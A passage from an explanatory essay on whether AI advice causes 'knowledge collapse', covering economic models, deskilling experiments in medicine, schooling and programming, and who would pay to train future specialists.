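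An elasticity above 4 is high, meaning that a 10 per cent cut in the reward for learning would make people cut their effort by more than a third. Doctors can't respond that strongly, because medical schools and licensing bodies require years of study whatever the reward. In the model, better AI erodes general knowledge in such fields without destroying it. Amateur investors or self-taught programmers, who can stop learning whenever they like, fit the collapse case better.

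As early evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia in subjects that ChatGPT covers well. People now share less in public, but this doesn't show that programmers know less, since many may be getting the same answers elsewhere.

### Limiting AI's accuracy, and other remedies

Acemoglu and colleagues find that very accurate AI advice discourages learning, so a regulator could improve decisions in the long run by adding random errors to the advice, which they call "garbling". The best policy starts with a temporary moratorium on AI's context-specific advice, which forces people to learn until general knowledge reaches a level from which it can recover. The regulator then permanently caps the advice at the accuracy that serves people best. A society that still has plenty of general knowledge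 can skip the moratorium.

A cap would be hard to defend. Today's patients would get worse advice so that future doctors might know more, and users could turn to AI from a country without a cap. The regulator would also need to know roughly where the collapse threshold lies, which nobody has measured. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, mentions other ways to make people rely less on AI. It also recommends professional networks, public forums and open repositories, because pooling knowledge always helps in the model. But the benefit grows slowly, since in large communities each tenfold increase in size raises the precision that AI can safely reach by only a fixed amount.

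Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that adds to general knowledge by itself, for example by finding proofs that a computer can check. In that case general knowledge never falls to zero, although better AI advice still lowers it. AI already contributes a lot to mathematics, so mathematics looks like one of the fields least likely to lose its general knowledge. The part that people understand could still shrink if AI's proofs are too long for anyone to follow.

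In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Real societies have older experts who teach, edit and keep up standards, and who are rewarded when the people they help succeed. Robbins compares them to grandmothers. In every human population anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and go on providing for younger relatives. If some people add to general knowledge however capable AI becomes, that knowledge can no longer settle at zero.

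The example above supports Robbins on collapse. If older experts contribute 1 per cent of what all learners contributed before AI, people in the last row get the general part right 71 per cent of the time instead of never. But only 54 per cent of decisions then succeed, compared with 65 per cent without AI, so the experts prevent the collapse but not the decline. Today's beginners will also be the older experts of 2060, so if few people learn a field now, few will be able to play the grandmother's part later. Robbins's proposal to create senior posts for auditing and correcting what AI produces would help while there are still experts to fill them.

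The economist Thiemo Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the deeper cause of knowledge collapse is what markets reward. Companies earn a great deal by predicting what particular people will do and little by replicating results or checking claims, and AI widens the difference. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and civic bodies to look after shared knowledge that anyone can audit, and to reward people for verifying it. He says knowledge has already collapsed in some skilled trades, especially in Britain, where employers had less reason to train workers who could easily take their skills elsewhere, but he gives no figures. If this is true, training can decline without AI, and capping AI's accuracy would not restore it.

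### One AI source or several

AI could also weaken what specialists know by blending it with everyone else's opinions. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly revise their beliefs by listening to one another and to an AI system that learns from those beliefs. If the system updates quickly, it trains on opinions it has already shaped and counts the repetition as new evidence. Above a certain speed, no way of weighting people's views reliably improves society's beliefs.

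The paper also compares one global system with several specialised ones. In a society of farmers and nurses, a global system might give farmers' views a weight of 70 per cent on every subject. Its answers about both crops and infections would then rest mostly on the views of people who know crops. Giving nurses more weight would improve the medical answers but worsen the farming ones. Two specialised systems, each learning from the people who know its subject, avoid this trade-off. The paper proves that replacing them with a single global system always makes learning worse on at least one subject.

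The proof assumes that the global system uses the same weights for every subject. Real AI systems need not do so, and one that learned to give nurses' views more weight on questions about infections would avoid much of the problem. It would still depend on nurses who had formed their views from working with patients, not from the system itself. This is a reason to keep separate communities of specialists even if most people get their answers from one system.

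### Experiments on losing and gaining skill

The collapse model assumes that people learn less when AI helps them, but experiments show that this depends on how they use it. The best-known study of experts concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths, and counted only the examinations that the doctors did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. Because the researchers did not assign examinations at random, a change in the patients or the season could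 explain part of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
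| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill or lasting gain from the first phase to the last, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate change. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers tested them, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish doctors' loss of skill may be temporary. But hospitals that adopt AI seldom give it up, so the Polish doctors' situation is more typical.

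These doctors already had the skill, and AI may do more harm to people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a second used a version that teachers had helped to design, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only the usual resources, such as textbooks. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. When the researchers took AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils given hints largely avoided this harm, but their gains in practice did not carry over to work without AI.

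Adult professionals showed a similar loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to do two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The largest gap was in finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made and fixed more errors during the tasks. On average, AI did not make the work significantly faster.

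Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What they asked AI for | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A few answers, then all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeated checks and fixes | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Code first, then questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
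| Explanations of concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Programmers who used AI to understand the library scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the keener programmers may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Students in an American trial learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. The students allowed to use AI had spent less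 of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their gains, while the few who had AI write the essay lost theirs.

Supervised AI can also teach well. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British pupils, expert tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted and sent 76.4 per cent of them with at most one or two characters changed. Pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. How much people learn from AI may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

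Brookings accepts that an AI tutor can work but doubts that many students will use one. Most students ask chatbots for the answer, and would switch to a competitor if one refused to give it. The undergraduates in the American trial worked in a supervised laboratory for a fixed time, whereas students at home can stop as soon as the work looks finished.

Data from ordinary coursework suggest that many students use chatbots to do their exercises. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was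 31.3 per cent among high school students, and there was no change among ten-year-olds. The difference in speed disappeared in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

Students also retained less. On randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, college students' odds of solving a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a margin of error from 2 to 44 per cent. A student who would have solved 60 per cent of the word problems would now solve about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI during the test.

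Two smaller studies are consistent with this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, players' scoring rate rose by 1.95 points if they had no AI, 1.66 if AI's help was expensive and 1.32 if it was cheap, though the differences may be due to chance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached elite contests that ban it. The paper's explanation is that these contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Supervised exams and oral defences could do the same in other fields, and would also give students a reason to learn what AI could otherwise do for them.

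### Whether training pays

All these people had already decided to learn something, but AI's larger effect may be on whether people start. Suppose that training as a specialist costs 300,000, including lost earnings, and adds 60,000 a year to pay until AI makes the knowledge obsolete. If the chance of that is the same every year, the expected total of extra pay is 60,000 divided by that chance. Training breaks even at a chance of 20 per cent a year, when the extra pay lasts five years on average. The expected total is 400,000 at 15 per cent, which is more than the training costs, but only 240,000 at 25 per cent.

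The sum is less favourable for fields that take a long time to enter, because the knowledge may become obsolete before the extra pay begins:

| Yearly chance of obsolescence | Expected gain if extra pay starts at once | Expected gain if it starts after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200,000 | 929,000 |
| 10% | 600,000 | 354,000 |
| 15% | 400,000 | 177,000 |
| 25% | 240,000 | 57,000 |

With a five-year wait, the break-even point falls to about 11 per cent. A student who can leave the course when AI catches up would save part of the cost, which raises the break-even point somewhat. Interest lowers it, since money received later is worth less.

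Forecasts of AI progress lie on both sides of that line. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation corresponds to a chance of about 5 per cent a year, which makes training an excellent investment. In November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. A 50 per cent chance of that corresponds to about 16 per cent a year, which means a long training loses money. Both calculations assume that pay disappears as soon as AI can do the work, which is unlikely in fields that the law protects. Well-informed students could still reasonably make opposite choices.

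If many students stay away, experts become scarcer and their pay should rise. At a 25 per cent yearly chance of obsolescence, extra pay of 90,000 would bring the expected gain to 360,000 and make a short training programme worthwhile again. This correction is slow because students who respond to a surgeon shortage today will not operate for a decade. It also fails if students expect AI to end the shortage before they qualify. A field could therefore lose much of its next generation while pay for its current experts rises.

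### Who would pay for practice

Professions can train people without relying on ordinary junior jobs. New doctors work for years as residents under senior colleagues, electricians serve apprenticeships, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. A law firm could have trainees draft contracts even if AI would do it faster, just as schools still teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. AI could also create practice cases and comment on each attempt, and the evidence on tutors that give hints suggests this can work.

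Simulators are most useful when they can show trainees whether they made the right decision. A flight simulator can show that the aircraft would have stalled, but no simulator can reliably show whether a court would have accepted an argument or a company would have survived a merger. AI also learns fastest in fields with clear feedback, so simulators may train people best for work that AI is about to take over. Apprenticeship with an experienced person would then be the main way to learn the rest.

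Training apprentices costs employers more once AI can do the apprentices' work for less. Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm 60,000 a year and drafts documents worth 60,000, so the training costs the firm nothing. If AI can produce the same documents for 10,000, the trainee's drafting is worth only 10,000, and the firm loses 50,000 a year. Training one lawyer for four years then costs the firm 200,000.

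*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture that every farmer has reason to overgraze. Suppose a trained lawyer is worth 500,000 to ten firms together, and each firm gets a tenth of that because lawyers change jobs. A firm that trains one lawyer spends 200,000 and gets back 50,000. If all ten firms trained one, each would spend 200,000 and get back 500,000, but each would do better still by letting the other nine pay for the training. The damage stays hidden for years because existing experts go on working.

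Lovett expects the problem to arise where AI does the tasks that beginners learn from and universities cannot teach the same things. Nursing and the building trades are safer because beginners learn them through hands-on work. Whole professions have not yet declined in this way, and Lovett presents their decline as a prediction that evidence could refute.

Someone other than the individual firm would therefore have to pay for much of the training. Trainees could pay through fees or low wages, but adding 200,000 to the 300,000 in the earlier example lowers the break-even point from 20 to 12 per cent a year. Firms could pay if trainees agreed to stay for a time or repay the cost, though few people want to tie themselves to one employer in a changing industry. A levy on every firm in an industry removes the advantage a firm gains by not training. Britain has charged large employers 0.5 per cent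 of their wage bill since 2017 to fund apprenticeships. Governments can also pay directly, as the United States does through Medicare payments to hospitals that train residents.

Licensed professions are in the best position to keep training new specialists. A medical regulator can bar hospitals from hiring doctors who have not done a residency, and patients, insurers and taxpayers then share the cost of that training. Software and consulting have no such regulator, and they are among the fields where AI has taken over the largest amount of junior work.

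Whoever pays to train specialists has to decide years before knowing whether anyone will need them. A country that trains 1,000 specialists at 200,000 each and turns out not to need them has wasted 200 million. A country that needs specialists it has not trained would have to wait a decade or recruit abroad, from countries that may also have trained too few.
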